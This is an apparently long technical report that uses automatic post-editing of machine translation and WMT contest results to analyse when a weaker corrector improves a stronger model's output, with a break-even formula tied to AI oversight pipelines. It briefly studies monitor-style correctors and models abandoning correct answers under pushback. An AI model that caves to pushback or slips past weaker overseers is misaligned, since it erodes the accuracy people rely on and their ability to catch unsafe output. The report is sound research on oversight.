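# When a weaker model should correct a stronger one: lessons from machine translation post-editing

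## Post-editing and the idea of a weaker model correcting a stronger one

Post-editing is the correction of machine-translated text. A program drafts the translation, and a person checks it against the source text, changing what is wrong and leaving the rest. When a second program makes the corrections, the task is called automatic post-editing (APE). A related task, quality estimation (QE), predicts how good a translation is, or where its errors are, without changing the translation or comparing it with a correct one.

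*LangMark* (2025), a collection of 206,983 post-edited segments in seven language pairs, gives a fair picture of what human post-editors do. The source texts are English marketing documents from a software company. Professional linguists, each with more than five years' experience, corrected the drafts rather than rewriting them, using glossaries and lists of terms to leave untranslated. Much of what they fixed was small, such as capitals, spacing, word order and agreement, but some errors were more serious. A German draft translated a business "pitch" with the word for tar, and a Spanish draft turned a company's "our people" into something like "our nation". Errors like these are easy to miss because the sentence around them reads well.

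Each entry in such a collection is a triplet of source, machine output and post-edit. APE systems learn from these triplets. *A review of the state-of-the-art in automatic post-editing* (do Carmo, Shterionov and colleagues, 2020) explains that the post-edit has to be a corrected version of the machine output, not an independent translation, because the system has to learn what editors change and recognise the words that are already right.

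### The systems that write the drafts

Rule-based translation systems, the oldest kind, apply dictionaries and hand-written grammar. Statistical systems learn from large collections of translated text which phrases usually correspond, and use a separate model of the target language to pick wording that reads naturally. Neural systems learn both the correspondences and the natural wording in one network. Large language models (LLMs) learn from text of every sort and translate when prompted. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) write in *North Small Translate*, which describes a translation model from the company Cohere, that the field has moved almost entirely to LLMs. But the programme of the 2026 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main yearly contests, still includes a rule-based entry, whose author crossed existing dictionaries and translated existing rules (Machine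 Translate, *WMT26*).

Post-editing programs went through much the same stages, often with one kind of system correcting another. According to do Carmo and colleagues, the earliest ones patched known faults of rule-based translation. Around 2007 researchers placed statistical systems after commercial rule-based ones, because rule-based systems repeat their mistakes and a statistical model can learn to correct repeated mistakes. Others wrote rules to repair statistical output in heavily inflected languages. Neural correctors entered WMT's automatic post-editing (APE) contest in 2016, and by 2019 all the drafts to be corrected were neural too.

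Weak correctors have a precedent in the hand-written repair rules, which researchers used to improve the output of translation systems even though the rules could not translate a sentence themselves.

### One sentence, corrected and measured

*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects examples that leading translation systems get wrong. One is an English sentence about two nurses who must be men, given the record they hold. Czech requires a choice of gender, and the leading systems chose the feminine *sestry*. The table shows one of their outputs, a post-edit that changes only what is wrong, and the benchmark's translation.

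| | Text |
|---|---|
| Source | The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record. |
| Machine output | Tyto dvě nové sestry sdílejí světový rekord mužů na 100 m. |
| Post-edit | Tito dva noví zdravotníci sdílejí světový rekord mužů na 100 m. |
| Independent human translation | Dva noví zdravotníci společně drží světový rekord v běhu mužů na 100m. |

The usual measure of the distance between a draft and its correction is translation edit rate, or TER. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) defines it as the smallest number of edits needed to make the output match a reference translation exactly, divided by the reference's length in words (the average length, if there are several references). A lower score is better. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a run of words somewhere else. Every edit counts as one,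 no matter how long the run is or how far it moves. Punctuation marks count as words, and a wrong capital counts as an error.

Here the output needs four replacements: *Tyto* becomes *Tito*, *dvě* becomes *dva*, *nové* becomes *noví*, and *sestry* becomes *zdravotníci* ("health workers", masculine). The post-edit has twelve words, counting "100", "m" and the full stop separately, so

TER = 4/12 = 33%.

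The machine made one mistake, the gender, and Czech grammar spreads it over four words.

Against the independent translation the same output does worse. With "100m" split in two, that reference has fourteen words, and the output needs five replacements and two insertions, so TER is 7/14, or 50%. The extra edits come from the translator's different wording and are no fault of the machine. Snover and colleagues met the same effect in translations from Arabic: the average rate was 49.6% against four ordinary references and 33.5% against a single one that an annotator had made, usually by editing the output itself. They call the version with a purpose-made reference human-targeted TER, or HTER. (In their definition the ordinary references still set the length in the denominator.)

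However, a post-edit used as a reference favours the draft it was made from and anything worded like that draft. The independent translation is correct, but it needs six edits over twelve words to match the post-edit, an edit rate of 50%, while the faulty output has a rate of 33%.

BLEU, which is older than TER, measures how many runs of words the output shares with the reference. Of the machine output's 12 single words, 8 appear in the post-edit, as do 7 of its 11 pairs, 6 of its 10 triples and 5 of its 9 runs of four. BLEU is the geometric mean of these shares, here 0.61, and it includes a penalty for outputs that are too short. A higher score is better.

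BLEU and TER compare strings. COMET is a neural network trained on translations that people had graded, and it predicts the grade from the source, the output and a reference. CometKiwi uses only the source and the output, so it is a QE system and can score new output that has no reference. The scale is hard to interpret. Zouhar and colleagues note that the reference-free COMET score in their study falls between 60 and 80 for most translations. It can also score worse translations higher. On their evaluation set of 911 examples, it averaged 60.4 for the human translations and 69.8 for Google Translate's, although Google Translate failed at least 96% of the examples. They chose these examples for being hard, so the score would be more reliable on ordinary text.

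### Why anyone would use a weaker corrector

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Many alignment pipelines resemble post-editing. A language model, the generator, writes an answer, and a corrector rewrites, blocks or grades it before it reaches a user or a training set. The corrector is often less capable than the generator.

In translation, having a weaker model correct a stronger one would be an odd choice. When Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere needed examples of good post-editing to train on, they had a stronger LLM correct their own base system's drafts and kept only the pairs in which the revision got a better automatic score than the draft.

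Alignment developers have reasons to choose a corrector weaker than the generator. A corrector has to run on every output, so a small one is cheaper to run, and if it works with many generators it needs training only once. This is the idea behind Aligner, a small model that rewrites larger models' answers. Developers may also have studied an older, smaller model for years and have decent grounds for expecting it to behave, whereas the newest generator's behaviour is still in doubt. Sometimes the corrector is a person, who becomes the weaker party without anyone choosing this as the generator grows more capable.

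Human translations no longer reliably rank first in WMT evaluations. WMT's annotators mark errors in the human reference translation just as they do in the competing systems' output, and Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, looked up where it ranked. In 2022 and 2023, a human translation came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, it came first in none of three: it ranked second for Japanese to Chinese, eighth for English to Spanish, and sixth and ninth for English to German, which had two references. In 2025, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, human translations reached the winning group in only six of fifteen pairs.

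These figures do not show that machines now translate better than the best human translators. Reference translations vary widely in quality. Annotators found errors in 19% to 87% of the reference segments that Kim and colleagues examined, depending on the language pair. Producing a translation is also a different skill from correcting one. The translation record is at most a precedent for human oversight of AI systems, where the task is to judge whether an answer is honest or safe.

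### Rewriting, flagging, scoring and choosing

A weak model can take four roles. It can rewrite the output, flag the wrong words and leave the repair to something else, score the output as a whole, or choose among several candidates.

Cohere's pipeline contains all four, though it doesn't deliberately use weak models. A judge model marks the faulty spans in a draft and another model repairs them, repeating for up to ten rounds or until no major error remains. Another part of the pipeline picks the best of several translations and adds it to the training data only if a judge scores it above 70. WMT (2026) runs contests in marking error spans and predicting scores, and has added a yes-or-no task in which systems decide whether a segment is free of errors and can be released without a human check. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues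 (2026) had LLMs choose a translation by comparing candidates two at a time and voting. On the previous year's test data, this clearly beat scoring each candidate separately.

The roles differ in how much damage a bad corrector can do. A rewriter can introduce errors that the generator never made. A chooser can do no worse than the worst candidate it is given, and no better than the best. Flags and scores are harmless until a person or program acts on them. A competent editor can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds, but a program that rewrites every flagged sentence may spoil a good one.

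Scoring translations may also demand less of a model than producing them. The findings of WMT's 2026 evaluation contest are subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the programme that Machine Translate reproduces.

### Weaker at what?

"Weaker" can mean worse at the whole task. In this report, a "weaker corrector" is weaker in this sense, so it does worse than the generator when each does the job alone. "Weaker" can also mean worse at finding or repairing a particular error. Often a model is weaker in both respects, and then its corrections are unlikely to help much. For example, a model that assumes the nurses are women will find nothing to correct in *sestry*.

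But a model that translates poorly can still judge translations well if it is given a description of the likely mistake, as Zouhar and colleagues show. Each example in their benchmark includes one or more rules, written by its contributor, that describe this mistake. For the nurses, the rule is that the Czech must not use *sestra* or a similar feminine word. Qwen 3.7 Flash translates these examples poorly. When it graded translations without the rules, it gave its own an average of 86.2 out of 100 and the human ones 73.9. With the rules, the same model passed 99.0% of the human translations and 7.5% of its own.

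Being good at the whole task did not make up for a missing rule either. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best machine translator in the comparison, but without the rules it graded its own output above the human translations, 95.3 to 90.8, although only about four in ten of its translations satisfied the rules. Across all six models used as checkers, rankings based on the rules scored 90.5 for agreement with human rankings, where 100 is perfect agreement, compared with 34.9 for rankings from grading without the rules. People had graded only a handful of the systems, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

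The rules help models produce a correct text as well as check one. LLMs that saw the rules before translating satisfied them 89.8% of the time, up from 7.3%. When the models wrote their own rules first, the figure was 13.0%, so nearly all of the advantage came from the contributor, who already knew what the difficulty was. Similarly, do Carmo and colleagues say that APE is worth adding only if it uses something the translation process left out, whether a different technique or new data. All of this evidence concerns translation. A weaker model that is told what fault to look for might also catch it in a stronger model's dishonest or unsafe answer, but that is an inference, and somebody would still have to know the fault.

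The question is therefore when, and in which of the four roles, a corrector that is worse at the whole task is still good enough at the errors actually present to improve the generator's output. The bar is the do-nothing baseline, the score of the generator's output with no edits. WMT's *Shared Task* (2020) on APE sets the same bar, with a baseline system that leaves every sentence as it is. In the first of these contests, in 2015, none of the seven entries beat the baseline.

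## Calculating whether correction will help

Whether a corrector beats the do-nothing baseline depends on three numbers. The generator's accuracy, a, is the share of its outputs that are acceptable before editing. The fix rate, f, is the share of faulty outputs that the corrector makes acceptable. The break rate, b, is the share of acceptable outputs that it makes faulty.

An acceptable output survives correction with probability 1 − b, and a faulty one becomes acceptable with probability f. Accuracy after correction is therefore

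a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f.

Subtracting the original accuracy leaves the gain:

gain = (1 − a)f − ab.

The first term is the repairs and the second is the damage. The gain is positive only when a is below the break-even accuracy, f/(f + b).

Suppose a corrector fixes 30% of faulty outputs and breaks 10% of good ones. Its break-even accuracy is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Out of 1,000 outputs from a generator with an accuracy of 0.70, the corrector fixes 90 of the 300 faulty ones and breaks 70 of the 700 good ones, a gain of 2 percentage points. If the generator's accuracy is 0.95, the corrector fixes 15 and breaks 95, a loss of 8 points, because there are fewer faulty outputs to fix and more good ones to break.

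In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) expresses the same condition as a ratio. To break even, f has to be 3 times b when the generator's accuracy is 0.75, and 19 times b when it is 0.95. At 0.95, even a corrector that repaired every fault (f = 1) would do harm if it broke more than one in 19 good outputs.

### Measured rates

Several groups have split LLM self-correction, in which a model revises its own answer, into these two rates. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured them for eleven models, calling f the "critique score" and 1 − b the "confidence level". On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, two of these now-dated models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, had almost the same break-even accuracy, about 88%. GPT-3.5 Turbo started below it and became more accurate after revising, while GPT-4 Turbo started above it and became less accurate.

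Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, ran a larger study of 29 open models and found that revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 model-task combinations. A high fix rate is not enough. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B repaired a larger share of its errors than Olmo-3.1-32B did, but it also overturned more of its right answers and ended up worse off.

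Reitich's experiment involved two different models. One model solved 500 arithmetic problems alone, then solved them again after seeing the other's worked solutions.

| Model giving the final answer | Source | Accuracy before | f | b | Break-even | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yang and colleagues | 81.3% | 33.8% | 4.4% | 88% | +2.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Yang and colleagues | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 88% | −1.5 |
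| Olmo-3.1-32B | Zhang | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Zhang | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
| Llama 3.2, shown Mistral's solutions | Reitich | 83.8% | 39.5% | 27.2% | 59% | −16.4 |
| Mistral, shown Llama 3.2's solutions | Reitich | 34.6% | 80.4% | 5.8% | 93% | +50.6 |

Some of these fix rates probably overstate the model's ability to correct errors. On a yes-or-no question, any change to a wrong answer makes it right, so f is only the rate at which the model changes wrong answers. The problem is milder with multiple choice. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) points out that on a four-option question, a model that detects its answer is wrong and guesses among the other three will be right 33.3% of the time. Luck helps much less in translation, because there are many ways to change a faulty translation into another faulty one.

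Formatting can also inflate f. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, noticed that a scoring program marks an answer wrong if it can't find the answer in the model's text, so a second attempt that merely states the answer legibly counts as a repair. In twelve combinations of model and task where such failures were common, they found that changes in legibility affected the scores more than changes in the answers did.

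This may explain one of the largest gains in Zhang's study, where revision raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K from 17.4% to 43.0%. Yang and colleagues had measured the older Llama 3 model of the same size at 71.0% there before any revision. The first-attempt score of 17.4% is therefore probably due more to unfinished or unreadable answers than to bad arithmetic, though Zhang's published counts aren't enough to confirm this.

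### How the corrector's ability affects the result

The formula does not include the corrector's own accuracy at the whole task. A program that cannot translate a sentence, such as a set of hand-written repair rules, can still have a decent fix rate and a very low break rate.

However, if the corrector discards every output and does the task itself, accuracy after correction is the corrector's own accuracy, so a weaker corrector always makes the results worse. A weaker corrector that rewrites can therefore help only if it replaces bad outputs more readily than good ones.

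The corrector's ability affects which outputs it changes and how well it repairs them. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits each rate into two factors. The fix rate, f, is the chance of noticing a fault multiplied by the chance of repairing it once noticed. The break rate is the chance of a false alarm multiplied by the chance that the resulting rewrite spoils the output. A model may be good at noticing faults but bad at repairing them. If a claim concerns an obscure fact that the model never learned, flagging the claim and asking the model to try again almost never produces the right answer, so f stays near zero however good the detection is.

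Small models tend to do badly on both rates. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), models answered questions and then faced pushback. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters gave up 31.0% of its right answers, 3.9 times the rate at which it corrected its wrong ones. That ratio puts break-even accuracy at about 20%, so pushback would help only a model that was wrong more than about 80% of the time. In models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the two rates were about equal, which puts break-even at about 50%, far below the accuracy of any generator that a developer would want to deploy. At 14 billion parameters, the largest size tested, break-even was about 59%. The estimates for the larger models are noisy because those models made few errors to correct.

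In those experiments each model revised its own work. Reitich's arithmetic experiment is closer to a weaker model correcting a stronger one, although the stronger model did the rewriting. Mistral solved 34.6% of the problems alone and Llama 3.2 solved 83.8%. After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers, a respectable rate given such poor help, but it also abandoned 114 of its 419 right answers. Reitich saw similar damage in code. Llama broke 28 of 357 working programs when it revised them by itself, and 100 when it also had material written by Mistral.

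The information a corrector has matters as well as its capability. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash correct its own transcripts of speech. Without the recording, it introduced errors into between 13% and 32% of the transcripts that were already right, depending on the material. In one case it changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". With the recording, the range fell to between 1% and 3%. The recording may not account for the whole improvement, because the instructions also differed, but the text-only instructions were stricter about leaving text unchanged.

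The rates also depend on the generator. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) found that GPT-3.5, which was 66% accurate, repaired 26.8% of its errors on harder GSM8K problems, while a DeepSeek model that was 94% accurate repaired only 16.7%. Li's explanation is that strong models no longer make the easy mistakes. Most of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, whereas most of DeepSeek's were faulty logic or misreadings of the problem.

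If that is right, a better generator weakens the case for correction both by raising a and by lowering f. The evidence is thin, though. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and repaired 5, so its true fix rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%, and the models themselves sorted the errors into types. Still, the margin is small at this level of accuracy, since breaking five of DeepSeek's 470 right answers would have cancelled out the five repairs.

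Correction doesn't always help when the generator's accuracy is low, either. In another of Reitich's experiments, Qwen 2.5 chose between two Llama 3.2 solutions to each GSM8K problem. This raised overall accuracy from 71.8% to 74.0%, but lowered it by 2.2 points on the longest problems, where Llama was least accurate. Qwen's fix rate on those problems was about 4% and its break rate was 7.5%. Reitich chose to group the problems by number of sentences after trying six ways of grouping them, so this is only a hint, but it is plausible because problems that are hard for the generator are often hard for the corrector too.

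All of these experiments scored answers or transcripts as right or wrong, so using the same arithmetic for honesty or safety is an inference. The identity holds for any yes-or-no standard of acceptability, but the rates will have to be measured again for each new one.

### When some faults matter more than others

The break-even rule treats a repaired fault and a spoiled output as equally important. Let H be the value of removing a fault and C the cost of spoiling a good output. Correction then pays when

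(1 − a)fH > abC.

With f = 0.3, b = 0.1 and a generator accuracy of 0.99, H/C has to exceed

(0.99 × 0.1)/(0.01 × 0.3) = 33.

In 10,000 outputs, this corrector removes 30 faults and spoils 990 good outputs. That trade would be absurd for ordinary translation errors. But many developers would accept it if the faults were usable instructions for making a weapon and the spoiled outputs were just vaguer than they should be. So a corrector that lowers average quality can still be worth running against rare, severe harms. The rarer the faults, the more severe they must be to justify correction. Here a fault must be more than 33 times as bad as a spoiled output, and if the stronger model's accuracy were 0.999, the required ratio would be 333.

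This argument does not apply to every corrector aimed at a severe harm. H must be the value of the faults that the corrector actually removes. If it catches rude answers but misses subtle dangerous ones, the danger of those it misses does not justify the damage it does to other outputs. C is small only when spoiled outputs are merely less useful. If the corrector sometimes turns a safe answer into a dangerous one, C for those outputs is as large as H, and the harm from them can easily outweigh the benefit of the repairs.

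Reducing the break rate usually helps more here than raising the fix rate. Cutting b from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the required ratio from 33 to 3.3, while raising f from 0.3 to its maximum of 1 lowers it only to 9.9. One way to cut b is to add a filter that passes only suspicious outputs to the corrector.

Zhang proposes a similar weighting, with an added penalty for computation, but tests only the case in which making a correct answer wrong counts as much as correcting a wrong one. Choosing a different weight requires a judgement about consequences that can't be derived from accuracy figures.

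### Sentence counts from the translation contests

WMT's automatic post-editing contests provide counts of the sentences that correctors made better and worse. For the 2020 English–German contest, *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee, Freitag and colleagues, 2020) compared each entry's edits with a professional's post-edits of the same 1,000 sentences. A sentence counted as improved if its translation edit rate (TER) fell and as worsened if it rose.

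The best run changed 905 sentences, improving 625 and worsening 177. The worst run changed 724, improving 267 and worsening 314. Its TER was 32.00, slightly worse than the 31.56 for the unedited translations.

The organisers define "precision" as the share of changed sentences that improved. For corrections of English–German neural translations, it averaged 0.34 in 2018, 0.46 in 2019 and 0.58 in 2020. The first rise reflects better correctors, since the 2019 contest reused the 2018 test set, as *Findings of the WMT 2019 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee, Federmann and colleagues, 2019) explains. Worse drafts probably explain much of the second rise. In 2019, 25.2% of the drafts needed no change, compared with about 7% in 2020.

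Precision depends on the generator even if the corrector stays the same. The corrector from the first example has f = 0.3 and b = 0.1. Of the outputs it fixes or breaks, 56% are fixes when the generator's accuracy is 0.70, but only 14% are when the accuracy is 0.95. The 2019 English–Russian contest came close to the second situation, with 61.4% of the drafts already perfect. On average, the entries improved 24% of the sentences they changed and worsened 55%.

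These counts don't give f and b directly. The best run on the 2020 test set worsened 177 sentences, but only about 70 drafts were acceptable to begin with, if acceptable means perfect. At least 107 of the worsened sentences must therefore have been faulty already. The 625 improved sentences can't simply be counted as fixed either, because a sentence that goes from six errors to four is still not acceptable. Another 103 sentences changed without any change in TER. TER also penalises any edit to a draft that the professional left alone, even when the new wording is just as good.

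To measure f and b, each output must be judged before and after correction by the same standard of acceptability. Overall accuracy before and after is not enough, as Reitich shows with a result Huang and colleagues published for GPT-4. GPT-4's score on 200 maths problems fell from 191 to 183 after self-correction. It could have broken as few as 8 right answers and fixed none of its 9 errors, or broken as many as 17 and fixed all 9, so the break rate is somewhere between 4% and 9% and the fix rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

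## What happened to automatic post-editing as translation systems improved

The arithmetic above implies that a corrector helps less as its generator improves, even if the corrector gets no worse. WMT's APE contest provides ten years of evidence on whether this happens in practice, with drafts ranging from poor to nearly perfect.

### How the contest worked

The organisers ran several thousand sentences, usually English, through a translation system and had people post-edit the results. Entrants trained their correctors on most of the resulting triplets of source sentence, machine draft and post-edit. In 2020 they had 7,000 triplets per language pair, plus 1,000 for tuning, and in many rounds they also had millions of artificial examples. Entrants then corrected about 1,000 new drafts from the same system without seeing the post-edits. They did not know what the translation system was and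 could not retrain it.

An entry's score was the TER between its output and the human post-edits. The TER of the untouched drafts, called the starting TER, is therefore both the do-nothing baseline and a measure of how good the generator was. This baseline is hard to beat because TER penalises even harmless rewording.

*Findings of the Quality Estimation Shared Task at WMT 2024* (Zerva, Blain and colleagues, 2024) lists the starting TER for every round up to 2024 and how much the best official entry changed it. A negative change is an improvement. The last column gives the change as a share of the starting TER.

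| Year | Languages | Text | Drafts | Starting TER | Best entry's change | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | English–Spanish | News | Statistical | 23.84 | +0.31 | +1% |
| 2016 | English–German | IT | Statistical | 24.76 | −3.24 | −13% |
| 2017 | English–German | IT | Statistical | 24.48 | −4.88 | −20% |
| 2017 | German–English | Medical | Statistical | 15.55 | −0.26 | −2% |
| 2018 | English–German | IT | Statistical | 24.24 | −6.24 | −26% |
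| 2018 | English–German | IT | Neural | 16.84 | −0.38 | −2% |
| 2019 | English–German | IT | Neural | 16.84 | −0.78 | −5% |
| 2019 | English–Russian | IT | Neural | 16.16 | +0.43 | +3% |
| 2020 | English–German | Wikipedia | Neural | 31.56 | −11.35 | −36% |
| 2020 | English–Chinese | Wikipedia | Neural | 59.49 | −12.13 | −20% |
| 2021 | English–German | Wikipedia | Neural | 18.05 | −0.77 | −4% |
| 2022 | English–Marathi | Mixed | Neural | 20.28 | −3.49 | −17% |
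| 2023 | English–Marathi | Mixed | Neural | 26.60 | +1.13 | +4% |
| 2024 | English–Hindi | Mixed | Neural | 46.36 | −19.29 | −42% |
| 2024 | English–Tamil | Mixed | Neural | 24.71 | −0.47 | −2% |

Some of the relationship between starting TER and gain is arithmetic, since no entry can take 19 points off a TER of 16. But the gain as a percentage of starting TER follows a similar pattern. In the three contests that started above 30, the best entries removed between 20% and 42%. In the five that started below 20, they removed at most 5%.

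### From statistical to neural drafts

In 2018 the organisers ran two tracks with the same language pair and the same kind of text, one using drafts from a statistical system and the other using drafts from a neural system. Chatterjee, Negri and colleagues (2018), in *Findings of the WMT 2018 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing*, report that the best entry in each track gained 6.24 points on the statistical drafts and 0.38 on the neural ones. Weaker entrants don't explain the difference, because the team that won the statistical track came second in the neural track, 0.04 points behind the winner.

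The neural track also had less training data, about 13,400 triplets compared with 28,000, which Chatterjee and colleagues give as a second reason for the small gains. It was probably not the main reason, because the best entrant in 2016 gained 3.24 points on statistical drafts with fewer than 15,000 triplets and older methods.

The statistical rounds also show how much a better corrector can add when the drafts stay about the same. Turchi and Negri, in *Test Data EN-DE MT_PBSMT APE Shared Task WMT18*, describe the 2018 statistical test set as a sample from the dataset used in 2016 and 2017. The starting TER hardly moved over those three years, but the best gain nearly doubled, so the improvement must have come from better correctors and more training data. Progress on the neural drafts was slower. On the test set used in both 2018 and 2019, the best gain rose only from 0.38 to 0.78. Human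 judges rated none of the 2019 German entries significantly better than the raw drafts.

In 2019, no automatic post-editing system scored better than the unedited drafts for English–Russian. The drafts were very good, and Russian is heavily inflected, which makes it harder to correct. Chatterjee and colleagues say in their 2020 findings that separating these two difficulties would take further analysis.

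Large gains returned in 2020 because the drafts were worse. The organisers switched from IT texts to Wikipedia articles and translated them with neural systems that nobody had adapted to such articles. The best entries gained 11.35 points for German and 12.13 for Chinese.

Human judges confirmed these improvements. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave the German drafts an average of 71.5, the best-rated entry 82.2 and the human post-edits 83.5, with no significant difference between the last two. The improvement for Chinese was smaller, from 74.0 for the drafts to 77.2 for the best-rated entry, which was still well below the 86.3 for the human post-edits.

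### The rounds of 2021 to 2024

In 2021 the contest again used German translations of Wikipedia, but the drafts were much better, and the best gain fell from 11.35 points in 2020 to 0.77. Bhattacharyya, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing*, note that more than 35% of the 2021 drafts had a TER between 0 and 5, up from about 7% of the German drafts in 2020. The two years are fairly comparable, although a different team won in 2021.

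The contest moved to Marathi in 2022, and the best entry improved TER by 3.49 points. In the next round, every official entry did worse than the baseline, although the task should have been easier. The organisers kept the same translation system, language pair, training data and mix of subjects, and the starting TER was worse (26.60 instead of 20.28), leaving more errors to correct. A team that submitted two months late improved on the baseline by 0.86 points.

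Bhattacharyya, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the WMT 2023 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing*, blame the uneven quality of the drafts in the test set. About 45% were perfect or nearly so, compared with 10% the year before, and another 20% were so bad that they had to be retranslated from scratch. These bad drafts raised the average TER but gave the correctors little they could repair.

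In the break-even formula, the generator's accuracy was higher in 2023, although its average TER was worse. The explanation is plausible, but the organisers arrived at it after seeing the results. The entrants had also changed, and the 2022 winner did not enter, so weaker correctors may be partly responsible.

One of the 2023 teams used GPT-3.5 for the post-editing. It changed at least 93% of the sentences and more than doubled the TER, to 54.59 with one prompt and 58.55 with another. Human judges gave the second prompt's output 64.79 out of 100 and the unedited drafts 65.86, so much of the rewording was probably harmless.

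In 2024 the same two teams corrected Hindi and Tamil drafts, with 7,000 training triplets for each language. The best gain for Hindi was 19.29 points, the largest in the contest's history. The best gain for Tamil was 0.47 points, which was not statistically significant. The Hindi drafts varied widely in quality, while about half of the Tamil drafts had a TER below 5.

One team corrected the drafts in both languages with the same LLM, xTower, which explains the errors in a translation and then rewrites it. The corrections gained about 19.3 points on the Hindi drafts and 0.17 on the Tamil ones. xTower may also have been better at Hindi than at Tamil, but only an enormous difference in ability would explain the whole gap.

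### How much of this is due to the generator?

Bhattacharyya and colleagues found a correlation of more than 0.83 between the starting TER and the best entry's gain for 2015 to 2022. The correlation fell to 0.78 when they added the 2023 round. It is 0.81 over all fifteen rows of the table.

However, most of this correlation comes from the three contests with the worst drafts. Without them, the correlation is only 0.33. Five contests had a starting TER between 23.8 and 24.8, and their results ranged from a loss of 0.31 points to a gain of 6.24. Very bad drafts reliably left room for improvement, but in the other contests, average draft quality was a poor predictor of how much correction would help.

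The table shows a strong association, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the generator, because the language, subject matter, amount of training data and strength of the correctors all changed along with it.

How repetitive a text was explains little about how much entries could improve it. The organisers also considered this factor because a program can reuse a correction it has learned. But no entry improved the Russian text of 2019, the most repetitive in the series, whereas the best entry gained more than 11 points on the German Wikipedia text of 2020, which was the least repetitive.

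The two tracks of 2018 are the best-controlled comparison, because the year, language pair and kind of text were the same and the leading team was strong in both. However, their training data differed. The 2024 comparison avoids that problem and includes a single corrector working on both sets of drafts, but the languages differ. In both comparisons the gain was many times larger on the worse drafts, so draft quality was probably a major cause of the difference.

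The two Marathi rounds kept even more factors constant. They showed the opposite pattern, at least if quality is measured by average TER, but they fit the pattern if it is measured by the share of drafts that need no correction. Recognising those drafts in advance would therefore help, and WMT made this a separate task in 2026.

A cleaner experiment, which the contests never ran, would have several generators of different quality translate the same sentences. One corrector, trained on the same number of examples from each generator, would then edit all the drafts.

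### The 2025 correction task

WMT changed the format in 2025. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction task with 1,000 segments for each of six language pairs. The drafts came from WMT's main translation contest, whose organisers had chosen texts for their difficulty. For the first time, LLMs wrote most of the drafts. Entrants received each draft with an automatic quality score and its suspected errors marked.

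The organisers ranked the systems by average change in CometKiwi, so the results can't be added to the TER table. Three teams submitted six systems. The organisers added two baselines that used the LLM Gemma 3 27B, one to repair the marked errors and the other to retranslate the source without using the draft.

| System | Method | Czech | Icelandic | Japanese | Russian | Ukrainian | Chinese | Average |
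|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurreyPAI-S1 | Retranslates, choosing among six LLMs | +0.019 | +0.037 | +0.010 | +0.020 | +0.016 | +0.018 | +0.020 |
| Phrase-S1 | Improves fluency, reasoning in steps | +0.003 | +0.032 | −0.006 | −0.004 | −0.003 | −0.002 | +0.003 |
| Post-editing baseline | Repairs marked errors | 0.000 | +0.007 | −0.008 | +0.002 | +0.004 | −0.005 | 0.000 |
| Retranslation baseline | Ignores the draft | −0.002 | +0.008 | −0.005 | −0.001 | −0.003 | +0.002 | 0.000 |
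| Pacifico | Explains the errors, then corrects them | −0.008 | +0.019 | −0.018 | −0.016 | −0.008 | −0.007 | −0.006 |
| Phrase-S3 | Corrects errors only | −0.008 | +0.027 | −0.016 | −0.019 | −0.016 | −0.006 | −0.006 |
| Phrase-S2 | Improves fluency | −0.011 | +0.025 | −0.018 | −0.024 | −0.020 | −0.009 | −0.010 |
| SurreyPAI-S2 | Blanks out marked errors and refills them | −0.007 | −0.010 | −0.013 | −0.008 | −0.014 | −0.013 | −0.011 |

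Only two systems beat the post-editing baseline on average, and their gains were small. Lavie and colleagues estimate that two translation systems must differ by at least 0.048 on CometKiwi for there to be an 80% chance that human ratings would also show a significant difference. The winner's gain was less than half that. A difference must be about 0.0046 to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant on CometKiwi itself, and the runner-up gained only 0.003. These thresholds come from comparisons between whole translation systems, so they are only a rough guide to the value of corrections.

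The winning system came first in 157 of the 160 batches of segments that the organisers used to compare the systems, and it was the only one to improve translations in all six languages.

But the winner used the quality score to choose one of six LLMs, which then translated the source again, so it was hardly a post-editor. The organisers published each system's gain divided by its edit rate, and the winner's figures imply about 1.25 edits for every word of the draft. Its result therefore shows that a well-chosen set of LLMs could produce better translations than the average draft, at least according to CometKiwi (other metrics were less favourable), but it isn't evidence that a weaker corrector helps.

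In one baseline, Gemma translated from scratch and scored the same on average as the drafts, so by this metric it was about as good at translation as the generators. In the other, it edited the drafts with the errors marked, and the average score again did not change. A corrector about as capable as the generators therefore did not improve their drafts on average.

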